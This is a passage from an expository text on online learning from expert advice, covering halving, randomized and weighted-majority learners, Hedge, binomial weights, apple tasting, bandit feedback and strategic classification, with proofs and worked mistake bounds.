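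The rule does badly because it always copies a member of the pool, and "always no" is not a member. The halving algorithm has no such restriction, since the majority view need not match any single expert's. But the restriction makes sense when the hypotheses are actions a player can take, or when people need to understand the chosen model. Chase and Mehalel prove that under this restriction, the best expected number of mistakes is at most a constant times L log T, where L is the Littlestone dimension and T is the number of rounds. For some pools, this bound is tight up to a constant factor.

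### Halving the bound

With a better choice of p, a randomized learner makes at most (1/2) log2 N mistakes on average, which is five for 1,024 experts. The proof is like the one for halving, but it tracks (1/2) log2 S instead of log2 S, where S is the number of survivors. Let r be the share of survivors who predict 1. The quantity (1/2) log2 S starts at (1/2) log2 N and never falls below zero, so the bound holds if the learner chooses p in each round so that its chance of a mistake is never greater than the drop in this quantity.

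If the right answer is 0, a share 1 − r of the experts survives. If it is 1, a share r survives. The learner's choice therefore has to meet two conditions:

p ≤ (1/2) log2( 1/(1 − r) )

1 − p ≤ (1/2) log2( 1/r )

The two left-hand sides add up to 1, so a suitable p exists whenever the right-hand sides add up to at least 1. Their sum is

(1/2) log2( 1/(r(1 − r)) )

The product r(1 − r) is at most 1/4, so the sum is at least (1/2) log2 4 = 1. One valid choice of p is the smaller of 1 and the right-hand side of the first condition. The expected number of mistakes over all rounds is at most the total fall, which is at most (1/2) log2 N.

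When the survivors are evenly split, the learner has to predict 1 with probability 1/2. If 60% of them predict 1, it should predict 1 with probability about 0.65, slightly more than the 0.6 that comes from following a random survivor. If at least three quarters agree, it can follow them without randomizing, because a mistake would remove at least three quarters of the survivors and lower the tracked quantity by at least 1.

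| Learner | Limit on mistakes | N = 1,024 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving algorithm | log2 N, with certainty | 10 | 19 |
| Following a random survivor | ln N, on average | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Choosing p as above | (1/2) log2 N, on average | 5 | 9.97 |

With 1,024 arbitrary experts, no randomized learner can guarantee fewer than five mistakes on average. The adversary can have each expert predict the digits of a different ten-digit binary number, and decide each of the first ten answers by a fair coin toss. Any learner then makes five mistakes on average in those ten rounds, and one expert still matches all ten answers.

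### The randomized Littlestone dimension

For a particular pool, the best expected number of mistakes may be lower than (1/2) log2 N. Filmus and colleagues found the exact value by allowing paths of different lengths in Littlestone's trees and measuring the average length of a random walk down each tree. The adversary tosses a fair coin at each question to choose the path. Any learner therefore has a one-half chance of being wrong at each step, and its expected number of mistakes is half the average length of the walk. The randomized Littlestone dimension is the largest such value that the adversary can reach, or approach as closely as it likes, over all the pool's trees.

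Filmus and colleagues also give a learner that achieves this value. Let RL(V) be the randomized dimension of a set V. When the survivors disagree about question x, the learner chooses p to make the larger of these two numbers as small as possible:

p + RL(V_0(x)) and 1 − p + RL(V_1(x))

For each of the two answers the adversary can give, the expected total is the chance of a mistake now plus the expected number of later mistakes. Where possible, the learner makes the two totals equal, so that the adversary gains nothing by choosing one answer over the other.

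Suppose one of four parts is faulty and the adversary asks about them in turn. The learner predicts yes with probability 1/8 for the first part, 1/4 for the second and 1/2 for the third, stopping once it knows which part is faulty. Its expected number of mistakes is 7/8 wherever the fault is. If the first part is faulty, the learner errs with probability 7/8 in the first round and then stops. If the fourth part is faulty, the three rounds contribute 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Following a random surviving expert in that case would give 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2, or about 1.08 expected mistakes, which is worse than the deterministic guarantee of at most one.

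For N singletons, the same calculation gives 1 − 1/2^(N − 1), which is very close to 1 when N is large, so randomizing barely lowers the bound. For the sixteen thresholds in the device example, randomizing lowers the bound from four mistakes to two.

These pools lie near the two ends of the possible range, because the randomized optimum is always at least half the deterministic optimum and at most equal to it. The upper limit holds because a randomized learner can choose not to randomize. For the lower limit, we can make any randomized learner deterministic by always predicting the answer it is more likely to give. Whenever the deterministic version is wrong, the randomized one had at least a one-half chance of being wrong.

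The saving is only in the expected number of mistakes. Against the coin-tossing adversary with 1,024 experts, a learner expects five mistakes but has about a 5% chance of making eight or more. The learner that chooses p as above can exceed halving's limit of ten. When 60% of the survivors are right and it randomly picks the minority's answer, its mistake removes only 40% of the survivors, whereas every mistake under halving removes at least half.

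## When the best expert makes mistakes: weighted majority and multiplicative weights

The halving algorithm discards an expert after one mistake, so its log2 N bound holds only if some expert is perfect. Learners that keep using experts that have made mistakes have bounds that depend on k, the best expert's number of mistakes.

### How one mistake defeats halving

Suppose experts A, B and C advise a learner that uses halving. In round 1, A predicts 0 while B and C predict 1. The right answer is 1, so the learner removes A. In round 2, B and C both predict 1, but the right answer is 0. The learner makes a mistake and removes them both, leaving its list empty. A makes no more mistakes, but the learner no longer uses A's predictions. If the learner predicts 0 whenever its list is empty, an adversary can make the right answer 1 in every later round. The learner's mistakes then grow without limit,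 while A's total stays at one.

The learner cannot detect the problem when it removes A, because the answers so far still fit the assumption that B or C is perfect. It can detect the problem only when no expert is left. This happens when all the remaining experts give the same wrong answer, which the assumption rules out.

Errors in the revealed answers cause the same problem. If someone records one answer wrongly, the learner eliminates every hypothesis that predicted the correct answer, including the true one.

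### Starting again with the full pool

The simplest repair is to put all N experts back on the list whenever it becomes empty. This divides the game into phases, each of which ends when every expert has made at least one mistake since the phase began. The best expert makes only k mistakes in the whole game, so at most k phases can end.

Within a phase, the learner makes at most log2 N mistakes while at least one expert survives, plus one more in the round that empties the list. The k completed phases therefore contribute at most k(log2 N + 1) mistakes, and the unfinished phase at the end contributes at most log2 N. In total,

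M ≤ (k + 1) log2 N + k

With 1,024 experts, the learner makes at most 65 mistakes if the best expert makes five, and at most 560 if the best expert makes fifty. Each mistake by the best expert can lead to eleven by the learner, because each restart discards the record of which experts have erred. If the best expert errs in more than about 5% of the rounds, tossing a coin would give a better guarantee.

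A learner that knows a limit on k can instead remove each expert at its K-th mistake, where K is greater than k. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) gives a bound for this rule of order K log N, again a product of the two quantities. The paper uses a related vote anyway because it has too many experts for the learner to store a weight for each.

### The weighted majority algorithm

Littlestone and Warmuth replaced the product with a sum. Their weighted majority algorithm has one parameter, β, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

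1. Every expert starts with weight 1.
2. In each round, the learner adds up the weights of the experts that predict 0 and of those that predict 1.
3. It predicts the answer with the larger total. If the totals are equal, it may predict either.
4. If the learner was wrong, it multiplies the weight of every expert that was also wrong by β.

With β = 1/2, an expert whose weight has been cut three times has one eighth of a vote. It can regain influence without its weight rising, because the other experts' weights fall when they err.

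The proof follows the total weight W in the way that the proof for halving follows the number of survivors. At the start, W = N. When the learner makes a mistake, the experts that were wrong hold at least half of W. Their share shrinks by the factor β and the rest stays the same, so the new total is at most

W/2 + βW/2 = W(1 + β)/2

In rounds without a mistake, W does not change. After M mistakes, it is therefore at most N((1 + β)/2)^M. The best expert has lost weight at most k times, so its own weight is at least β^k, and the total cannot be smaller than that:

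β^k ≤ N((1 + β)/2)^M

Taking logarithms and solving for M gives

M ≤ (k ln(1/β) + ln N) / ln(2/(1 + β))

The bound also holds if the learner lowers the weights of erring experts in every round, including rounds when its own prediction was right. The learner does not need to know k.

Setting β = 0 gives the halving algorithm, since one mistake then reduces an expert's weight to zero. If k = 0, the formula becomes ln N / ln 2, which is log2 N. If k is greater than zero, ln(1/β) is infinite and the formula gives no limit, which is consistent with what happened to the learner advised by A, B and C.

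With β = 1/2, the bound is

M ≤ 2.41(k + log2 N)

Doubling the number of experts therefore raises the mistake bound by as much as one extra mistake by the best expert would. The bound still falls if the new experts include one that makes at least two fewer mistakes than the current best.

The learner also benefits if several experts are good. When K experts make at most k mistakes each, their combined weight is at least Kβ^k, so N/K replaces N in the mistake bound. If 128 of 1,024 experts make at most five mistakes each, the bound with β = 1/2 falls from 36 to 19 mistakes.

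### Choosing β

The table gives the limits for 1,024 experts, rounded down.

| Learner | k = 0 | k = 5 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving with restarts | 10 | 65 | 560 |
| Weighted majority, β = 0.2 | 13 | 29 | 171 |
| Weighted majority, β = 1/2 | 24 | 36 | 144 |
| Weighted majority, β = 0.9 | 135 | 145 | 237 |

A small β works well when the best expert rarely errs, because bad experts quickly lose their weight. If the best expert errs often, a small β also removes much of that expert's weight. A β close to 1 preserves more of it, but the learner then needs many mistakes to distinguish the best expert from the others.

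In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) give a Bayesian interpretation of β. A learner that lowers the weights of the wrong experts in every round assigns weights as if the answers came from one expert whose predictions each had a β/(1 + β) chance of being wrong. That chance is one in three when β = 1/2 and zero when β = 0. The mistake bound holds even if the answers do not arise this way.

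If the learner knows k, it can choose β so as to make the bound small. According to Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1996), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, a suitable choice gives

M ≤ 2k + 2√(k ln N) + log2 N

When k is large compared with log2 N, the learner makes little more than twice as many mistakes as the best expert.

Sometimes the best expert changes during the game. One may be excellent for the first thousand rounds and useless afterwards, while another improves. The second expert may by then have so little weight that the learner takes a long time to start following it. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore analysed a version that stops lowering an expert's weight once it falls below a fixed fraction of the average. If the game divides into s stretches, each with its own best expert, its mistakes total at most a constant times the sum of s log N and the mistakes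 those experts make in their own stretches. The algorithm does not need the starting times of the stretches as input.

### Why a deterministic learner can make twice as many mistakes

No deterministic learner can avoid the factor of two in front of k. Suppose there are only two experts, one that always says 0 and one that always says 1. The adversary always announces the opposite of the learner's prediction, and exactly one expert is right in each round. After 2k + 1 rounds, the learner has made 2k + 1 mistakes. The two experts have also made 2k + 1 mistakes between them, so one of them has made at most k.

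The learner's regret over T rounds is therefore at least T/2. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) uses this example to show that no deterministic algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than T.

With more experts, the adversary can first split the pool in half repeatedly, as it does when one expert is perfect. With 1,024 experts, nine such rounds force nine mistakes and leave two experts without a mistake. The adversary then makes these two disagree every round and forces another 2k + 1 mistakes, for a total of 2k + 10. When N is a power of two, the adversary can force any deterministic learner to make 2k + log2 N mistakes in the same way. For 1,024 experts, that is 20 mistakes when k = 5 and 110 when k = 50, while the best limits in the table are 29 and 144.

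### Binomial weights

The 1996 paper by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues closes part of this gap with an algorithm that runs halving on a larger pool of experts. The learner has to know an upper limit k on the best expert's mistakes. It replaces each expert with variants that each reverse its advice in a different set of at most k rounds and copy it in the rest. One variant of the best expert reverses exactly the wrong predictions, so the pool contains a perfect expert, as halving requires.

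If the game lasts T rounds, each expert has as many variants as there are ways to choose at most k of the T rounds. This number grows with T, and the mistake bound would grow with it. The algorithm avoids this by removing variants only when the learner makes a mistake, so variants need to differ only in the rounds where the learner errs, no matter how many other rounds there are.

Take three experts and k = 1, and suppose the learner makes four mistakes. Give each expert five variants. One always copies the expert, and each of the other four reverses the expert's prediction at a different one of these mistakes. At least one of the 15 variants is right at all four mistakes. But each mistake removes at least half of the remaining variants, leaving at most seven, then three, then one, then none, so the learner cannot make four mistakes.

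The adversary can force three, as in this game:

| Round | Advice from A, B, C | Variants for 1 and for 0 | Learner predicts | Right answer | Variants left of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 9 and 6 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 3 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

In round 1, four of each expert's five variants copy its advice and one reverses it. After the learner's mistake, A and B have one variant each, because both have made their one permitted error, while C still has four. By the end of round 3, B and C have each made two mistakes. A has made one, so it must be the best expert, and the learner makes no more mistakes by following it.

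The learner does not have to list the variants. It can calculate how many each expert has left from the number of mistakes that the expert and the learner have made. These counts are sums of binomial coefficients, which is why the method has the name binomial weights. Writing C(q, ≤k) for the number of ways to choose at most k things out of q, the learner's limit is the largest whole number q for which

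2^q ≤ N × C(q, ≤k)

With 1,024 experts, this gives a limit of 26 mistakes for k = 5 and 137 for k = 50. The limit is never higher than the one for weighted majority, even with the best choice of β. Part of the difference arises because the weighted majority proof overestimates the algorithm's mistakes. With three experts and k = 1, the weighted majority formula gives a limit of five mistakes for the best β, but the algorithm makes at most three for any β between 0 and 1/2.

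Binomial weights are almost optimal for very large pools. The 1996 paper proves this using a guessing game that the mathematician Stanisław Ulam proposed. One player picks a number from 1 to N, and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions, to which the first player may give up to k false answers. Each possible number represents an expert, and each answer that would be false for that number counts as one of the expert's mistakes. Joel Spencer's solution of the game implies that no deterministic learner can beat binomial weights by more than one mistake if N is large enough. Large enough here means on the order of 2^(2^k), which is already about four billion for k = 5.

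But the learner needs to know k. If it sets k to 1 and every expert errs twice on rounds where the learner also errs, all the variants disappear, leaving it in the same position as a halving learner with an empty list. Cesa-Bianchi, Helmbold and Panizza (1998) point out that binomial weights can fail this way when the best expert does worse than expected, while weighted majority keeps a guarantee even with a badly chosen β.

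### Randomized weighted majority

A learner can avoid the factor of two by making random choices that the adversary cannot see. In the randomized weighted majority algorithm, the learner picks one expert at random in each round, with probability proportional to the expert's weight, and copies that expert's prediction. It then multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by β, whether or not the learner's own prediction was right.

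Let F be the share of the total weight held by the experts that are wrong in a given round. The learner errs with probability F, and the total weight shrinks by the factor 1 − (1 − β)F, which is at most e^(−(1 − β)F). Over the whole game, the sum of the F values is the expected number of mistakes, E[M]. The final total is therefore at most N e^(−(1 − β)E[M]), and it is still at least β^k. Taking logarithms gives

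E[M] ≤ (k ln(1/β) + ln N) / (1 − β)

The randomized learner's advantage comes from rounds in which the weight is almost evenly split. If 51% of the weight is on the wrong answer, the total weight falls by a fraction of about (1 − β)/2 for either learner, but the deterministic learner is certain to make a mistake, while the randomized learner makes one with probability 0.51.

As β approaches 1, the factor multiplying k approaches 1, whereas for the deterministic algorithm it approaches 2. With 1,024 experts and β = 0.9, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.05k + 69.3. The second term is large because a β near 1 reduces the weights of mistaken experts slowly, but it matters little if k is in the thousands.

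Devanur (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, writes β as 1 − ε and simplifies the bound, for ε up to 1/2, to

E[M] ≤ (1 + ε)k + (ln N)/ε

The first term grows with ε and the second shrinks. They balance when ε = √(ln N / k), which gives at most k + 2√(k ln N) expected mistakes. For 1,024 experts and k = 50, β is about 0.63, and the more exact formula gives a limit of 81. A learner that knows the number of rounds T but not k can use T in place of k to set ε, since the best expert cannot make more than T mistakes. Its regret is then at most 2√(T ln N).

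### Hedge and the learning rate

The same method works when the experts make no predictions. Suppose an investor must choose one of N funds each day, and each fund then has a loss between 0 and 1. The investor wants a total loss close to that of the best fund. Algorithms that solve such problems by multiplying weights after each loss are called multiplicative weights methods, and the standard one is Hedge.

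Hedge gives each expert the weight e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and η is a positive number called the learning rate. It chooses expert i with a probability p_i proportional to that expert's weight. When every loss is 0 or 1, this is the randomized weighted majority algorithm with β = e^(−η).

In a round where expert i has loss ℓ_i, the learner's expected loss is Σ p_i ℓ_i. The total weight changes by the factor Σ p_i e^(−ηℓ_i). Since e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2 when x is not negative, and since no loss exceeds 1,

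Σ p_i e^(−ηℓ_i) ≤ 1 − η Σ p_i ℓ_i + η²/2 ≤ e^(−η Σ p_i ℓ_i + η²/2)

Let L_H be Hedge's expected total loss after T rounds and L* the best expert's total loss. Multiplying the factors for all T rounds and comparing the result with the best expert's weight gives

e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL_H + η²T/2)

Taking logarithms gives a limit on the regret:

L_H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/2

The first term accounts for the regret incurred while finding the good experts, which is large when η is small. The second accounts for the regret from overreacting to individual losses, which is large when η is large. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* shows that the best choice is η = √(2 ln N / T), which makes the two terms equal and limits the regret to √(2T ln N).

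For 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.037 and the regret is at most 372, or 3.7% of the rounds. Over a million rounds, the bound rises to 3,723, which is less than 0.4% of the rounds. The regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer, even if the best expert is bad.

A learner that does not know T can start with a small guess and set η for a game of that length. Whenever the game runs longer than the guess, the learner doubles the guess, resets η, and starts again with equal weights. Because each phase is twice as long as the one before, restarting multiplies the regret bound by at most about 3.4. A similar method works when k is unknown.

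### The smallest possible regret

Copying a randomly chosen expert is not quite the best way to use the weights. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' 1997 paper lets the learner predict 1 with a probability p that differs from the share r of the weight behind that answer. The learner chooses p to meet two conditions:

p ≤ −ln(1 − (1 − β)r) / (2 ln(2/(1 + β)))

1 − p ≤ −ln(1 − (1 − β)(1 − r)) / (2 ln(2/(1 + β)))

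With β = 0, these are the conditions for the randomized learner that makes at most (1/2) log2 N expected mistakes when one expert is perfect. For any β, the expected number of mistakes is at most half of the limit for deterministic weighted majority. That is about 72 for 1,024 experts with k = 50 and β = 1/2. When the learner knows k and sets β accordingly, the bound becomes

E[M] ≤ k + √(k ln N) + (1/2) log2 N

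No learner can do much better. Filmus and colleagues state the optimal expected number of mistakes for every k and every pool of at least two experts as

k + Θ(√(k log N) + log N)

The symbol Θ means that the best possible regret lies between two constant multiples of the expression in brackets. When k is much smaller than log N, the log N term dominates, and most of the regret comes from finding out which experts are good. When k is much larger than log N, the square root term dominates.

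The square root comes from luck. If the adversary decides every answer by a fair coin toss and the experts guess at random, the learner makes T/2 mistakes on average. When N and T are large, the luckiest of the N experts makes about √(T ln N / 2) fewer mistakes than that, but the learner cannot know in advance which expert it will be.

With two experts who always say 0 and 1, Filmus and colleagues found the exact optimum:

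k + (k + 1/2) × C(2k, k) / 4^k

Here C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of 2k. For k = 50, the result is about 54 expected mistakes, compared with 101 for the best deterministic learner.

Results that ignore constant factors do not show this difference. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) correctly gives the optimal number of mistakes as Θ(log N + k) for both deterministic and randomized learners. But if the best expert errs in a quarter of the rounds of a long game, a randomized learner will err in little more than a quarter, while an adversary can make a deterministic learner err in half, the same rate as guessing by coin toss.

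For a particular set of hypotheses, the Littlestone dimension L takes the place of log N, so the optimal expected number of mistakes is k + Θ(√(kL) + L). The set of hypotheses for finding one faulty part among a million has dimension 1. If up to k of the revealed answers are wrong, the expected number of mistakes is about k plus a term of order √k, however many parts the machine has. The optimal learner removes a hypothesis only after it has made more than k mistakes.

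Filmus and colleagues also asked how soon an adversary can force these mistakes. If the game has no more rounds than the optimal number of expected mistakes, no learner can do better than tossing a coin in every round. With 1,024 experts and k = 50, that number is at least 55. The experts' advice may therefore be useless for the first 55 rounds, even if the game lasts millions of rounds and the best expert makes only 50 mistakes in total.

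### When the best expert is almost perfect

If k is small compared with log N, the learner does nearly as well as it would with a perfect expert. Brânzei and Peres (2018), in *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert*, prove that the optimal expected number of mistakes is then (1/2) log2 N plus smaller terms. For k between 1 and (ln N)/2, their upper bound is

(1 + 2k/ln N) × ((1/2) log2 N + (k/2) log2((log2 N)/k))

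With 2^20 experts (about a million), one of them perfect, the optimum is 10 expected mistakes. If the best expert makes one mistake, the upper bound is 13.9, and a matching strategy for the adversary forces at least 11.5. That one mistake adds between 1.5 and 3.9 expected mistakes for the learner, who can no longer rule out an expert the first time it errs.

The bound also covers predictions with more than two possible answers. To play optimally, the learner needs to know only how many experts have made each number of mistakes from 0 to k, and how each of these groups divides over the next answer. Ordinary multiplicative weights have a weaker bound here because its leading term is ln N, which is about 39% larger than (1/2) log2 N.

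The 1996 paper on binomial weights left open whether a randomized learner could always achieve half of that algorithm's mistake limit, give or take a constant, and this work grew out of that question. For the pool of 2^20 experts with k = 1, the limit is 24 and half of it is 12, which lies within the range above. Jacob Abernethy, John Langford and Manfred Warmuth showed in 2006 that a randomized learner can achieve this when N is large enough for the given k.

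Filmus and colleagues settled the question for all N and k. If D is the limit for binomial weights, the randomized optimum is at most D/2 plus a term of order √D. With only two experts, a term of that size is necessary, so the answer to the original question is no. For two experts and k = 10,000, D/2 is 10,000.5, but the best learner makes about 10,056 mistakes in expectation.

The optimal learner for each k needs k as an input, but Filmus and colleagues show how to do without it. They treat the learners for k = 0, 1, 2, and so on as experts and combine their predictions with another algorithm, similar in purpose to Hedge. If M* is the optimal mistake bound for the true k, the combined learner's expected number of mistakes is at most M* plus a term of order √(M* log M*).

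### The learner inherits the best expert's errors

All these bounds limit only how much worse the learner does than the best expert. If the best expert keeps making mistakes, the bound on the learner's mistakes keeps rising too, and the share of rounds in which the learner errs need not approach zero.

Suppose the best of 1,024 experts is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 rounds. A randomized learner that knows the best expert's number of mistakes, k, can limit its own expected mistakes to about 1,088. That is excellent in terms of regret, but the learner may still be wrong in more than a tenth of the rounds. An adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least 2,010 mistakes.

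Combining experts does not remove errors they all share. If a thousand weather forecasters rely on the same faulty thermometer, they may all be wrong on the same days. The weighted vote is unanimous on those days, so the learner is wrong too. It then multiplies every weight by the same β, which leaves each expert's share of the vote unchanged. The learner can have zero regret even if it predicts none of those days correctly.

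## What happens when the right answer is not always revealed

Under full feedback, each mistake by the halving algorithm rules out at least half of the remaining experts. In the three settings below, a mistake can rule out far fewer experts, or none, even though one expert is perfect. In the first, the learner sees the answer only after predicting 1. In the second, there are many possible answers and the learner is told only whether its prediction was right. In the third, people respond to the learner's rule by changing what the learner sees.

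### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple Tasting and Nearly One-Sided Learning*, studied a learner that sees the right answer only when it predicts 1, just as a person finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter, whose users can report spam that reaches the inbox but rarely check the spam folder. This learner has to risk a mistake to see an answer, unlike an agent that can query a mentor.

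The learner makes a false positive when it predicts 1 and the right answer is 0, and a false negative when it predicts 0 and the right answer is 1. Halving still works for false positives, because the learner sees the answer and removes at least half of the remaining experts. After a false negative, the learner doesn't see the answer, so it removes no experts.

Suppose two experts always say 0, while a third always says 1 and is perfect. If the right answer is never revealed, the majority vote stays at 0 and the learner is wrong in every round. With full feedback, it would make one mistake.

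A learner can avoid false negatives by predicting 1 whenever any surviving expert does. Every mistake is then a false positive that removes at least one expert, so the learner makes at most N − 1 mistakes, which is acceptable for a small pool but not for a large one.

In the example of the machine with one faulty part, suppose the learner sees whether a part is faulty only when it predicts that it is. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a compromise is to predict no the first 100 times a part comes up and yes the next time, as a check. The learner makes at most 100 false negatives, all on the faulty part. Each check follows 100 rounds with that part, so there are fewer than 100 checks. The learner therefore makes fewer than 200 mistakes, however many parts the machine has. In general, this rule makes about 2√T mistakes in T rounds, compared with one mistake under full feedback.

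### A deterministic algorithm for apple tasting

Chase and Mehalel extend this compromise to arbitrary experts. Their algorithm keeps a count d_i for each surviving expert i, which starts at zero:

1. Each surviving expert has the weight 2^(ηd_i), where η is a small positive number.
2. The learner predicts 1 if the survivors that say 1 have a total weight of at least N. Otherwise it predicts 0.
3. If it predicts 1 and the right answer is 0, it removes every expert that said 1.
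4. If it predicts 0, it adds 1 to the count of every survivor that said 1.

The count d_i is the number of false negatives the learner has made if expert i is the perfect one. Weights therefore rise here, whereas they fall in the weighted majority algorithm. At first the learner predicts 1 only if all N experts do. Later, a few experts that it has overruled many times can be enough to make it predict 1, even if nearly all the other surviving experts predict 0.

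The perfect expert limits the number of false negatives. Each false negative raises this expert's count by 1. Once the count reaches (log2 N)/η, the expert's weight alone is N, and the learner predicts 1 whenever the expert does. The learner therefore makes at most (log2 N)/η + 1 false negatives.

The total weight of the survivors limits the number of false positives. It starts at N, and each false positive removes at least N. Weight grows only in rounds where the learner predicts 0, and in those rounds the experts that say 1 have a total weight less than N. The learner multiplies their weight by 2^η, which is at most 1 + η when η is no more than 1, so each such round adds less than ηN. Over T rounds, the learner can remove at most N + ηNT, so it makes at most 1 + ηT false positives.

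Adding the two limits and setting η = √(log2 N / T) gives

M ≤ 2√(T log2 N) + 2

This counting argument is a little shorter than Chase and Mehalel's and gives a smaller constant, but the bound is still O(√(T log N)). For 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 634 mistakes. For a million rounds it would be over 6,000, so the learner gets a better guarantee by predicting 1 whenever any surviving expert does, which limits it to 1,023 mistakes.

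### When the apple-tasting bound is tight

Chase and Mehalel prove that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than order √(T log N) mistakes when N is between T and 2^T. Their adversary divides the surviving experts into about √(T/log N) equal blocks and has the blocks take turns predicting 1. Whenever the learner predicts 1, the adversary answers 0.

With 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, there are 32 blocks. A learner that always predicts 0 ignores each expert about 312 times, and the adversary can then declare any one expert perfect, which makes the learner wrong every time it ignored that expert. A learner that predicts 1 removes only about 3% of the surviving experts with each mistake, so it needs roughly a hundred mistakes to reduce the pool to 32.

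The lower bound also holds for smaller pools, as long as N is at least T^(1/2 + ε) for some fixed ε > 0. When N is at most √T, the best possible number of mistakes is of order N. Chase and Mehalel leave open the case of pools only slightly larger than √T.

### Apple tasting when the best expert errs

If the best expert makes at most k mistakes, the optimal deterministic bound is

Θ(√(T(k + log N)))

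Chase and Mehalel prove this for k ≤ T ≤ N < 2^(T/2). Their algorithm removes an expert only after its (k + 1)-th false positive, and gives an expert twice the weight for each additional false positive it is still allowed. A learner that doesn't know k or T can reach a bound of the same order by restarting with larger guesses for them.

Under full feedback, the bound contains the sum of k and log N, which does not grow with T. Here T multiplies both terms. Suppose T = 900 and k = 9, and the adversary divides the game into ten phases of 90 rounds. In phase i, only expert i says 1, and the adversary answers 0 whenever the learner predicts 1. If the learner predicts 1 fewer than nine times in some phase, the adversary makes 1 the right answer in all the other rounds of that phase. The learner is then wrong in all 90 rounds of the phase, while expert i is wrong fewer than nine times. If the learner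 predicts 1 at least nine times in every phase, it makes at least 90 mistakes, and every expert that always said 0 can be perfect. With full feedback, 1,024 experts and k = 9, weighted majority with β = 1/2 makes at most 45 mistakes, however long the game lasts.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give a randomized learner that does better. Its expected number of mistakes is at most k plus a term of order √(T log N), so the best expert's mistakes, k, are no longer multiplied by a factor that grows with T.

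### Which hypotheses are hard to taste

For a fixed set of hypotheses with a perfect member, Raman and colleagues show that the optimal expected number of mistakes over T rounds either stays bounded, grows as √T, or grows as T. When the right answer is always revealed, it can only stay bounded or grow as T.

The example of the faulty part shows how the middle case arises. If one of the machine's infinitely many parts is faulty, the number of mistakes has to grow as √T. But if all the parts except one are faulty, the learner can predict yes until its first mistake, which reveals the sound part, and it makes no more mistakes after that. Swapping yes and no makes no difference under full feedback, where the learner makes at most one mistake in either problem.

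Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order of the questions, as a company does when it decides which applicants to interview. They find a fourth possibility, in which mistakes grow without limit but no faster than the logarithm of the number of questions. Choosing the order helps little with the faulty part, where mistakes still grow roughly as the square root of the number of questions, but it helps a great deal with the device that fails when it gets too hot. The learner starts at the lowest temperature and works upward, predicting each time that the device will work. The first failure shows that the device also fails at every higher temperature, so the learner makes only one mistake.

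### Bandit feedback

When there are more than two possible answers, the learner may be told only whether its prediction was right. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after a gambler who sees only the payout from the slot machine they chose.

Suppose there are m possible answers and the learner predicts the one with the most votes. As in the horse race, if the learner is told only that its answer was wrong, it can remove only the experts that gave that answer, since any of the others may be right. The most popular answer has at least 1/m of the votes, so each mistake removes at least that fraction of the remaining experts. With ten possible answers, as many as nine tenths of them may remain after a mistake.

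A count like the one for halving gives the mistake bound. While more than m experts survive, let the learner's potential be

m ln(S/m) + m − 1

where S is the number of survivors. Once S is m or less, let the potential be S − 1. In the first stage, the potential falls by at least m/S for each expert removed, and a mistake removes at least S/m experts, so each mistake lowers it by at least 1. In the second stage, a mistake removes at least one expert and again lowers it by at least 1. The potential is zero when only the perfect expert is left. For N ≥ m, it follows that

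M ≤ m ln(N/m) + m − 1

With 1,024 experts and ten answers, the learner makes at most 55 mistakes, compared with ten under full feedback. An adversary that splits the survivors as evenly as possible and always answers "wrong" can force 49 mistakes. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* proves that the best deterministic bound is always of order m(log(N/m) + k + 1), where k is again the best expert's number of mistakes. For a randomized learner with a perfect expert, the expected number of mistakes is at most m log_m N, or about 30 in this example.

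The same paper shows how to convert any full-feedback learner for a set of hypotheses into one for bandit feedback. The new learner runs copies of the old one and treats them as experts. Whenever the feedback contradicts a copy's prediction, that copy splits into m copies, each assuming a different right answer. One copy always assumes the true answer, so it makes no more mistakes than the original learner would with full feedback. If the original makes at most L mistakes, there are never more than m^L copies. Applying the randomized algorithm to this pool gives a bound of order mL.

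Bandit feedback therefore multiplies the optimal number of mistakes by at most a constant times m for randomized learners, but the factor can be of order m log m for deterministic ones. When no hypothesis is perfect, bandit feedback increases regret by a smaller factor, of order √m, according to *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026).

### People who respond to the rule

If a bank publishes its rule for approving loans, applicants may open or close credit cards to meet it. The bank then sees their altered profiles instead of the original ones. Researchers call this problem strategic classification. In each round, the learner announces a rule, an applicant switches to an approved profile if they can, and the learner sees the resulting profile and the right answer. An expert is a rule, and a perfect expert would give the right answer for every applicant after they had responded to it.

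*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) describes a pool of experts for which halving makes a mistake in every round and never removes an expert. Suppose there is a standard profile, 0, and 1,024 special profiles. Expert i approves only special profile i. An applicant with profile 0 can switch to any special profile, and an applicant with a special profile can switch only to 0.

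In every round, an applicant who deserves a loan arrives with profile 0. At most one of the 1,024 experts approves any given profile, so the majority rule rejects every profile. The applicant has no reason to switch, and the bank makes a mistake by turning them down. Under expert i's rule, the applicant would have switched to profile i and received the loan, so none of the experts is wrong. The learner therefore removes nobody and announces the same rule in the next round.

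Here the learner sees the right answer every time, but halving still fails because the applicant responds differently to the majority rule than to any expert's rule. The vote can therefore be wrong even when every expert is right.

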